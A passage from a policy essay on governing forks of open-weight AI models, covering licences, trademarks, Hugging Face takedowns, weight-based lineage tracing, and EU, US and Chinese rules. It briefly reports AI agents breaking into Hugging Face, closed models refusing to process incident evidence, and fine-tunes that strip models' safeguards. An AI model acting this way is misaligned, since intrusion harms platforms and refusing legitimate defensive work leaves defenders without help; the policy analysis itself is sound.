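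The open source objection is partly about principle. People have been able to build on open source software without asking its author to approve their purpose, and a licence that forbids some uses gives the author back the power to decide. Fontana's practical objection is that custom licences have elaborate restrictions that may be well meant but are hard to interpret, which creates legal risk. Chae and colleagues reply that clearer rules would reduce uncertainty for researchers. A single standard policy would do this if most developers adopted it, but adding another licence to the existing 162 would not.

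Criminals can ignore a use policy, so it mainly influences lawful companies considering uses that the law allows but the developer doesn't, such as the military uses that DeepSeek's older licence prohibited. A large company may well comply. But then a private developer is deciding what lawful businesses may do, and Chae and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that this is defensible only when the rules are clear and proportionate and people broadly agree that the conduct is wrong.

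Adding such restrictions to most models seems to do more harm than good. They burden careful users, disappear from many forks and do little to stop criminals. The case for them is stronger where a few identifiable companies control a risky use and would take the terms seriously.

Restrictions on outputs are harder still to justify. *Output derivatives clause* (Duan, 2026) describes a licence that would require models distilled from the original model's outputs to stay under the same terms and carry a notice of their origin, and gives the Cursor case as one reason for it. A participant in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, asked whether such a clause could have any effect in copyright law. If developers may train on copyrighted books without following the authors' terms, others can argue that the same applies to training on a model's outputs.

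### What a trademark can protect

A sponsor has a firmer claim to its model's name. Trademark law stops people from using a name in ways that mislead customers about who made or approved a product. It applies even to people who never accepted the licence, and it doesn't depend on whether weights can be copyrighted. Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW both withhold trademark rights, though Apache lets people use the name to describe the origin of their work. A developer can therefore write that a fork is based on IBM's Granite, but shouldn't present it as an official Granite release.

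Control over the name lets a sponsor give up control of the weights while still deciding which versions count as its own. The Fedora Project has a similar power over Messmer's AI desktop, because anyone can build it but the project decides who can call it Fedora. Companies choosing a model can use the name to judge who tested it and who will fix it, if the sponsor acts against misleading copies.

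Meta requires the names of forks to begin with "Llama", which makes their ancestry easier to trace but also puts Meta's brand on models it hasn't tested, including some whose developers may have removed the safeguards. A trademark can't make developers credit the model they built on, as an attribution clause can. It might have helped Moonshot if Cursor had falsely claimed its endorsement, but Cursor hadn't mentioned Kimi at all. If someone strips the safeguards from Granite and publishes the result as an official version, IBM can demand a new name, but the same weights can then circulate under the new name.

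## What can hosting platforms control, and can a release be withdrawn?

If IBM wanted to stop people from downloading an unsafe, renamed copy of Granite, it could ask the sites hosting the copy to take it down. Most open-weight models reach the public through a few hosting platforms, above all Hugging Face. These platforms can act on forks that the sponsor has never heard of, but only on their own servers. Tse and colleagues consider access controls at platforms and at the companies that deploy models the main ways left to limit a model's use once its weights are public.

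### How many forks there are

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public models on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. By July there were about 2.9 million, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Nobody knows exactly how many are forks, because uploaders don't have to name a parent and Hugging Face doesn't verify the parents they do name. Xu and colleagues collected records in October 2025 that contain about a million links between a parent and a fork. That is probably an undercount, because most models name no parent and some of those are forks.

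Most families are broad and shallow, with many forks made directly from one original, but Laufer and colleagues found a few lines of descent nearly 40 generations long. New forks of language models are increasingly based on Alibaba's Qwen models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 prominent models and count forks with more than five downloads, excluding copies merely repackaged for personal computers. Qwen accounted for 1 per cent of new forks in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024, then fell to 11 per cent. A flaw in a popular Qwen model could therefore spread to many forks.

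Downloads are even more concentrated. In the records that *Economies of Open Intelligence* analyses, which run from June 2020 to August 2025, 2,875 models received 49.6 per cent of all downloads. That is about 0.15 per cent of the models then on the site. The paper also estimates how much of the traffic went to models made with particular techniques:

| Technique | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
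|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantising | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Adapters and similar cheap fine-tuning | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

These figures cover only the most popular models, and one model can count in more than one row. Still, they show that quantised copies have become important, since three groups that mostly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats received over 22 per cent of recent downloads.

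*Darwin Family* (2026), a paper about a family of merged models, gives a more detailed example. By the developers' own count, people had downloaded the official files about 33,000 times by April 2026, and versions repackaged by outsiders about 63,600 times. Roughly two-thirds of the downloads therefore came from pages the developers didn't control.

This concentration helps a platform check the models most people use, but it helps much less with a fork made for a few dozen people who want a model without safeguards. Among the 967,002 models in Wu and colleagues' data that were at least six months old and 300 megabytes in size, only 6.9 per cent had received two or more likes. A platform can't examine the rest by hand, and obscure models can still be harmful.

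### Gates, rules and scans

A platform can gate a model, so that people have to log in and accept conditions before they download it. Some developers also ask for contact details or approve each request. Gated models received about 3.6 per cent of downloads in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of models released under Apache 2.0 behind a gate on Hugging Face, which records each downloader's agreement to a separate acceptable use policy. This gives the developers evidence of consent, which they would need to enforce the policy as a contract. However, Apache 2.0 lets anyone who downloads the weights publish them elsewhere without a gate, and people who download that copy won't have agreed to the policy. A stricter licence wouldn't technically prevent this, although republishing the model might then breach the licence.

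Platforms also have content rules. Hugging Face's policy forbids malware, sexual material involving children and sexual content made without the consent of the person it depicts, among other things. The company can restrict access to a model, remove it or ask the uploader to make changes. Since May 2025 Civitai, a site that specialises in image models, has banned models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness, whether or not the images are sexual.

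Civitai's rule is easier to enforce because a moderator only has to recognise whom a model depicts. Under Hugging Face's rule, a moderator may also have to work out what the model is for and whether the person agreed. But Civitai's stricter rule also blocks harmless uses, and a ban on one platform works poorly if another will host the same files. The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

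The number of uploads makes any rule hard to enforce. About 733,700 of the models that Wu and colleagues found were less than six months old, which works out at

733,700 / 180 ≈ 4,100

a day, not counting any that somebody had already deleted. Platforms therefore depend on automatic checks and on complaints, and complaints usually arrive after people have started using a model. Choksi and colleagues give the example of GPT-4chan, a language model fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. Its developer used it to publish thousands of posts on the same board. Hugging Face eventually disabled downloads, but by then other people had copies.

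Automatic scans are much better at finding malware. Many older models are stored in a Python format called pickle, which can contain instructions that run when someone opens the file. Hugging Face scans uploads for suspicious instructions and known viruses. The newer safetensors format avoids most of the problem by storing only the weights and a description of how they are arranged.

These scans protect people from malicious files, but they don't test how the model behaves. A fork that will help with a cyberattack can contain only ordinary numbers and pass every scan. To detect it, the platform would have to run the model and ask it dangerous questions, which is expensive to do 4,000 times a day.

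### How to trace a fork from its weights

A platform could check an uploader's claim about a fork's parent by comparing the two models' weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA does this without downloading the whole model. A safetensors file begins with a list of where each weight matrix is stored, so the program can request a small part of each one. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes.

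The program takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large matrix. It chooses their positions according to the matrix's role, layer and size, so two models of the same shape are always sampled in the same places. It then treats the samples as two long lists of numbers, x and y, and calculates

similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|),

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |x| and |y| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The result is close to 1 if the two lists follow the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight so little that a fork stays near 1. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

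Somebody could hide a copy from this test by rearranging its weights without changing its behaviour, so the program also compares properties that such rearrangement doesn't affect. It combines all the evidence into a probability that one model descends from another.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on models whose developers had documented their origins. It picked the right parent from eight candidates in all 13 cases they scored. None of 107 incorrect pairings reached the reporting threshold of 0.90, and the highest was 0.66. This is encouraging, but the test was small. When a test produces no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which here is

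3 / 107 ≈ 2.8 per cent.

At that rate, checking a million unrelated pairs would produce 28,000 false accusations. The real rate may be far lower, but a platform would need a much larger test before it removed models automatically. Bin Adil and Aamir interpret the perfect score as "no errors at this scale".

The program also has known limitations. It found no match for SOLAR, which its developers built by extending an existing model from 32 layers to 48, because it doesn't yet align models of different depths. If a model has been compressed to 4 bits or fewer, the program may be unable to detect whether somebody also fine-tuned it lightly. Like any comparison of weights, it can't detect distillation. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim to catch an attacker who has the resources to retrain a model extensively.

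A merged model is roughly a weighted average of its parents, so the program can estimate each parent's share if it has the right list of possible parents. For one merge with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The estimates can be misleading if the list omits a true parent.

A sponsor can also mark a model before release, for example by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it probably descends from the original. Unlike comparing weights, this method can't help trace models that are already public. Tse and colleagues think that people can defeat both methods with some effort, but that tracing still makes anonymous misuse harder.

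A neutral service for tracing which model another was built from would help in disputes over copying. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying Qwen, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it. Hugging Face could provide such a service for the models it hosts and use it to find unlabelled copies of a model that a sponsor has withdrawn. It could use a match to identify a fork's origin, but not to determine whether the fork is dangerous.

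### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Researchers at the company Runway and a university in Munich developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, with computing power from another company, Stability AI. In October 2022, Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the platform to remove it, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property.

Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied publicly that there had been no breach. He pointed out that one of Runway's researchers had helped create the model, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI soon withdrew its request. One of its executives, Daniel Jeffries, explained that the company had been taking longer to release models because regulators and the public were worried about misuse.

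Stability AI's request to Hugging Face was about ownership, though the company may well have been concerned about safety too. Hugging Face would have had to decide which of two companies had the right to publish a model that both had helped to make. Taking the model down would have had little effect after the first few hours, because thousands of people were using it by then.

Runway deleted its own copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024 without a public explanation. Programs set to download the model from Runway's address stopped working, so other users uploaded replacements. *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks models created on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads, and two re-created copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second and fifth. Together they received 3.5 per cent of the downloads, although the model was by then almost three years old.

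### WizardLM-2 and Gemma

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2, a family of language models built on Mistral's open weights, and took it down within about a day. The team apologised and said it had accidentally missed a required test for toxic output. It planned to finish the test quickly and release the model again.

Other people had already copied the WizardLM-2 weights, and the models' permissive licence allowed anyone who had them to upload them again. The models were still in use more than two years later. *The One-Word Census* (2026) included WizardLM-2 among the 105 models it tested between July and early October 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that run models.

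The missed test doesn't mean that WizardLM-2 was unusually toxic, so the failure to recall it may have done no harm. But the team reacted about as quickly as a sponsor reasonably could, and was still too late to withdraw the model. If the test had revealed something serious, the researchers could only have warned people.

Google's withdrawal of Gemma in November 2025 was narrower. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a serious allegation against her, and Google removed the model from AI Studio, a website where people could try it. The company said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for answering factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's API and download its weights. The removal made casual users less likely to mistake Gemma's answers for facts, but it did not change the answers existing copies would give.

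### What happens to existing copies

Removing a model's page makes the model harder to find and stops new downloads from that address. Forks that are full fine-tunes keep working, but new users of an adapter have to find another copy of the base model. This usually isn't difficult for a popular model, as the replacements for Stable Diffusion 1.5 show.

A sponsor can instead leave the page up but end support, so that it no longer fixes problems, answers questions or recommends the model. Businesses that need help when a model fails may then switch to a newer one, though hobbyists may not notice the change. Choksi and colleagues observe that developers rarely update models after release, so support often ends without an announcement.

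Recalling a model would mean removing the copies people already have. A carmaker can write to registered owners, but a model's sponsor usually doesn't know who has copies. Even if everyone had to give their name before downloading the model, the sponsor could identify only the people who downloaded it directly, not those who got copies from them, and it couldn't delete any of the copies.

Publishing a corrected version is more useful, because many users want a better model and will replace the old one if it is easy. Software that fetches the latest files from the official page may even update automatically. But careful developers often set their software to use one particular version so that an unexpected change doesn't break their product, and they have to choose to update.

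Somebody also has to repeat the work of making each fork. Suppose a sponsor fixes a model whose downloads are divided like those of the Darwin family, with 34 per cent from the official page and 66 per cent from repackaged versions. Half of the official page's users update. Half of the repackaged versions get a new edition, and half of their users update too. The correction then reaches

(0.34 × 0.5) + (0.66 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 34 per cent

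of users, if each download represents one user. Fine-tuned forks would probably do worse, because their developers would have to train and test them again.

Under the licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5, users had to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. A cautious company might comply, but someone who prefers the old model, perhaps because the new one refuses more requests, can easily ignore this term.

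A withdrawal works best on models that few people can run themselves. If most users of a very large model reach it through a handful of cloud companies, the sponsor knows whom to ask to replace it. The companies may refuse, as the continued availability of WizardLM-2 suggests, but if they agree, their customers will get the correction at once. The sponsor has no such control over small models, many of which can run on an ordinary computer. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75 per cent of downloads.

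Tse and colleagues therefore say that if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after release, the wider community of platforms, developers and defenders has to respond. For a sponsor that wants to be able to change its mind, staged release is a better choice than relying on a recall.

### When a sponsor owns the platform

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face (The Next Web, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*). Nvidia publishes its own models and sells the chips that most other models run on. The purchase also gives it control over the main place where people find its competitors' work.

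Nvidia has good reasons to keep its promise. It profits when people run more models, whoever made them, and developers would leave a platform that shut them out. Removing Qwen to promote Nemotron would hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

A more realistic worry is that Nvidia will favour its own chips while keeping the site open to everyone. Wu and colleagues note that users can sort models by downloads or likes, and that models higher on the list are easier to find. Small changes to rankings or recommendations could steer people towards versions tuned for Nvidia's hardware instead of AMD's. Nvidia would also have a stake in disputes like the one between Runway and Stability AI if the model was its own or a rival's.

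Hugging Face also collects download data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses records more precise than the public ones, and Lambert and Brand got some of their historical figures directly from Hugging Face. An owner of Hugging Face with full access to this data could see before anyone else which competitors' models were gaining users and which kinds of fork people wanted.

Developers can publish elsewhere, but the leading alternatives have similar conflicts of interest. Alibaba, for example, runs ModelScope, the main Chinese platform. A sponsor can upload the same weights to Hugging Face and ModelScope in an afternoon, but it is much harder to move the discussions, links and records of which models were built from which that make Hugging Face useful for tracing forks.

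Nvidia could make its promise easier to check by publishing how the site ranks models, keeping a public log of removals and the reasons, and giving outside researchers the same download data its staff can see. Having an independent panel decide contested removals would also help, especially when the complaint concerns one of Nvidia's own models.

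## Who answers in law for a modified model?

Hugging Face can remove a dangerous fork from its site, but only governments and courts can fine the person who made it or order compensation for anyone it harmed. The European Union has detailed rules on who is responsible for a modified model, and they impose no duties as model developers on most people who make forks. The United States has so far relied mainly on voluntary arrangements, and its government left open-weight models out of the main one.

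### What the EU requires of a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much computing.

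A provider has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build the model into their products
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains that providers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. They must still publish some account of the training data, which sponsors withhold more often than any other information.

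Many open-weight models won't qualify for this exemption. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the licence has to allow use, modification and distribution without commercial restrictions, and charging for commercial use disqualifies a model. Muse Spark Open probably fails because large businesses need a separate agreement with Meta before they can sell access to it. Collecting personal data from downloaders also counts as payment, unless it is done strictly for security. A sponsor that records who accepts its use policy before letting them download the model could therefore lose the exemption.

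No provider gets the exemption for a model with "systemic risk". The Commission presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold it has said is under review, and it can also designate a model itself. The provider then has to test the model, including against attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 42 billion active parameters, the size of Muse Spark Open, would cross the line at about

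10²⁵ / (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 40 trillion tokens.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and Granite 3.0, have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The Act also lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. If the weights are open, such an order would not remove copies that others had already downloaded, just as copies of WizardLM-2 kept circulating after Microsoft withdrew it.

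### When a modifier becomes a provider

Anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes this figure as a rule of thumb, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that regulators will judge significance case by case. The Commission's *General FAQ* makes the figure sound more like a fixed limit, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one third.

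For the 8-billion-parameter model in the first section, which took 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, the limit is

(7.2 × 10²³) / 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

The fine-tune on 10 million tokens took 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 1/500,000 of the limit. To reach the limit, its developer would have to train the whole model on 5 trillion tokens.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took, the guidelines substitute fixed limits, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Freshfields gives these as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. In this example the substitute would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations, a seventh of the limit based on the model's actual training compute. So a sponsor that keeps its training figures secret can lower the threshold at which people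 who build on its model become providers. Our fine-tune would still be about 70,000 times too small. Even the limit in the Commission's earlier draft, around 3 × 10²¹ operations according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general-purpose AI guidelines*, was more than 6,000 times the computing our fine-tune used.

Some commercial forks exceed the limit of one third of the original model's computing. Cursor says Kimi accounts for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2. If so, Cursor added about three times what Moonshot had used, or nine times the limit. Cursor would then presumably be the provider of Composer 2 in Europe, if the model counts as general-purpose. Slaughter and May report that few modifications are likely to qualify at present, but that more may do so later.

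A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the change, including the data added and the computing power used. But a modifier who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The same test doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it takes. Alibaba could retrain a Qwen model for months without legally creating a new model, while an outsider who did the same training would become a provider.

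Freshfields says that when several organisations build a model together, the provider is typically whoever coordinates the project, although it may be the consortium itself. For a project like InstructLab, the provider would probably have been Red Hat or IBM rather than the volunteers who sent in examples. This legal responsibility would give a sponsor another reason, besides the cost of training, to keep the final say over what goes into a community model.

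### Compensation for harm

Europeans harmed by a model can't claim compensation under the AI Act, but they can use the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The Directive also makes a person liable as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it to others. Where safety rules set no other threshold, a modification can be substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. This test suits forks better than counting operations, because a short fine-tune could meet the test if it makes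 a medical chatbot recommend dangerous doses.

But the Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so an injured person usually couldn't use it against a hobbyist who uploads a fork. A company that builds the same fork into a product it sells can be liable. Courts will also have to decide whether a file of weights alone is a product, and which changes the sponsor of an open-weight model should have foreseen, given that it is widely known that people remove refusals.

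In the United States, an injured person would mostly have to rely on state laws about negligence and defective products, and courts are still working out when software counts as a product.

### The July letter and Anthropic's answer

The American debate about open weights intensified in July 2026 and was mainly about whether to restrict releases, particularly Chinese ones. On 16 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which Moonshot had already denied. The Treasury secretary said sanctions were possible. Nearly 200 start-ups asked the administration not to ban Americans from using Chinese open-weight models.

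Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM were among the first to sign. OpenAI and Google joined within days, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Red Hat and Amazon. Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

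The letter argues that open weights increase competition, let customers keep control of their data and give defenders tools as capable as the attackers'. It concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but opposes prohibition and calls for protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". It proposes no duties for people who modify models.

ComplexDiscovery points out that many signatories had commercial reasons to sign, but they could also cite a recent example. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month. Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence.

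Anthropic, which publishes no weights of its own models, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He agreed with the letter about competition and customer control.

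Amodei disagreed with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he worries that a capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He wanted "mandatory safety testing" of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation. He wrote that testing might also find that an open model is safe enough, and that modular training was a promising way to make one safer.

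Such tests could delay Anthropic's open-weight competitors, so Anthropic also has a stake in the proposal, although its own models would have to pass them too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, adds that Anthropic made much the same case six weeks before the letter, when the government cut off access to Anthropic's most powerful model.

Amodei has the better argument about timing, because a government that waits for demonstrated harm will be too late to stop the release of open weights. But his biology example doesn't settle whether openness helps attackers more than defenders overall, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that it sometimes helps defenders a great deal in cybersecurity.

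### What Washington has done

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June, set up a voluntary programme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. It also ruled out compulsory licensing. On 4 August, officials told AI companies that the programme's testing framework would leave out open models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, the framework covers closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It also says that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

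The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that companies that publish weights couldn't tell whether they were allowed to volunteer for testing. Officials also said at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

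The exclusion also covers Chinese models, although The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* notes that some officials had considered restrictions on open-weight models. A voluntary programme could hardly have made Moonshot take part. One lobbyist told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". That explains the exclusion of Moonshot and Alibaba better than that of Meta, which has worked with the government on other voluntary measures. Meta, Nvidia and four other companies later signed a White House accord agreeing to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls CNA describes cover how companies monitor their models and do not mention forks.

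Sorting models by how companies release them is also difficult because a model's release status can change. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and later opened it. If the reported definition is right, it could have qualified for government testing in April, when it was closed, but not in October, when it was open and a finding that it was dangerous would have mattered more.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act was introduced in Congress on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026). A House subcommittee passed it five days later. The bill would direct the Department of Commerce to promote American open models and publish assessments of foreign ones, including their safeguards against misuse, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). It would support models that "U.S. persons"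 develop and make available, and exclude models from companies that hostile governments control. This leaves unclear how the department should treat an American company's fork of Qwen.

The FRONTIER Act instead sets duties according to what a model can do. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would require developers of the most capable models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike a test of marginal risk, this standard would let a developer count a release's benefits, but it would also give a confident developer a lot of room to argue that its precautions are acceptable.

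Neither bill has much time. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act may well return, since a Democrat helped write the draft behind it.

### California, New York and China

Some American states already regulate the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report on each new model before they deploy it.

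California's law defines "deploying" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a company that publishes weights still has the duties that come with deployment. The law's security provisions concern unreleased weights, since anyone can download published ones. Someone who makes a small fork of a covered model doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition requires that person to have used the computing themselves. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. According to Saxena, the FRONTIER Act would replace both with federal rules.

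China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China and make them responsible for what the service generates. If a firm downloads a fork of Qwen and builds a public chatbot on it, the firm answers for the chatbot, whoever trained the weights. The Measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there, and it is less clear how they apply to a person who only uploads a fork.

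China's AI Safety Governance Framework began as guidance rather than law and reached version 3.0 in September 2026. Its first version, from 2024, warned that security flaws in a foundation model pass to the models people build from it.

| Rules | What brings someone under them | Would a small fine-tune be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models | Providing a general-purpose model, or changing one significantly | Probably not |
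| EU Product Liability Directive | Supplying a defective product commercially | Possibly, if it adds a hazard |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| White House framework | Volunteering a closed model for testing | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering a service to the public | Yes, if the modifier offers it as a service |

### Where should the duties fall?

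Opponents of special limits on open-weight models think these limits would mainly hurt domestic developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the single greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. This is a strong argument against banning ordinary models, which do little harm and can be replaced with foreign ones. It is a weaker argument against banning a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because competition doesn't compensate for that risk. Existing criminal law still applies to people who misuse a model, but it is usually enforced only after the harm has happened.

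Duties based on capability avoid burdening small models and apply before release, while the sponsor can still decide to keep the weights private. They also make it harder to avoid testing by choosing a different kind of release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade along these lines. Competition law would allow American companies to cooperate on security, and in return they would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. This would give companies a reason to release models as well as to test them.

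One country's tests cover only the developers it can reach, so American rules might delay a dangerous capability by only a few months. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, including China, and hopes that a shared interest in preventing biological attacks would make this possible. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, objects that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. His worry is reasonable for a statute that lists particular tests, but a legislature can require testing and leave the details to an agency that updates them.

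Duties on modifiers would fall on the people who change a model's behaviour. If these duties applied to every fork, though, they would cover thousands of new uploads a day, most of them quantised copies and harmless fine-tunes whose developers have no lawyers. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models, and a low threshold would have put those businesses under rules meant for Meta and Alibaba.

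Hosting platforms are easier to find than the people who modify models, but the Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model as its provider, not the repository that stores it. If platforms were legally responsible for every fork, they would probably remove doubtful ones without looking closely. It seems more workable to require platforms only to act on credible reports and to check forks of the few models that their original developers had found dangerous when modified. People could still move such forks elsewhere, as users of Civitai did, but fewer people would come across them.

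### Small changes with large effects

The amount of training is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes, which weakens every rule that counts computing. The hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* would have needed roughly 600 times more text to reach the Commission's one-third limit. A much shorter run can remove a model's refusals, and the person who publishes the result would normally not become a provider.

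Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that responsibility for a fork below the limit seems to stay with the original provider, even if it had no part in the change. This is a law firm's inference from the guidelines, which don't say so directly. It would also be hard to apply, because IBM, for example, can't document or fix thousands of forks it has never seen. If the inference is wrong, nobody has a provider's duties for the change.

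Orrick also finds an exception, based on the EU's general guide to product rules, for anyone who puts a modified model on the market under their own name or trademark. That would cover a company that fine-tunes Granite and sells the result under its own brand. It would be much less useful against an anonymous developer who removes the safeguards and keeps "Granite" in the title, so that developer would have less legal responsibility than the company.

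The AI Act does apply to some forks through other provisions. A company that builds a fork into a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, will have duties for that system from December 2027, however little it changed the model. The 2026 amendments also prohibit AI for making intimate images of people without their consent, regardless of how much computing was used to modify the model. But these provisions concern particular systems and uses, and don't make anybody responsible for testing a general-purpose fork that will now help with a cyberattack.

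The Commission could narrow the gap without a new law, because its underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk. It could state that deliberately removing the safeguards from a model with systemic risk counts as such a change, regardless of how much computing power the removal takes. Developers who adapt a model to sort invoices would be unaffected, while a company that sold a model stripped of its safeguards would have to test it and report incidents. The Commission would still have to find the developers who publish such forks anonymously.
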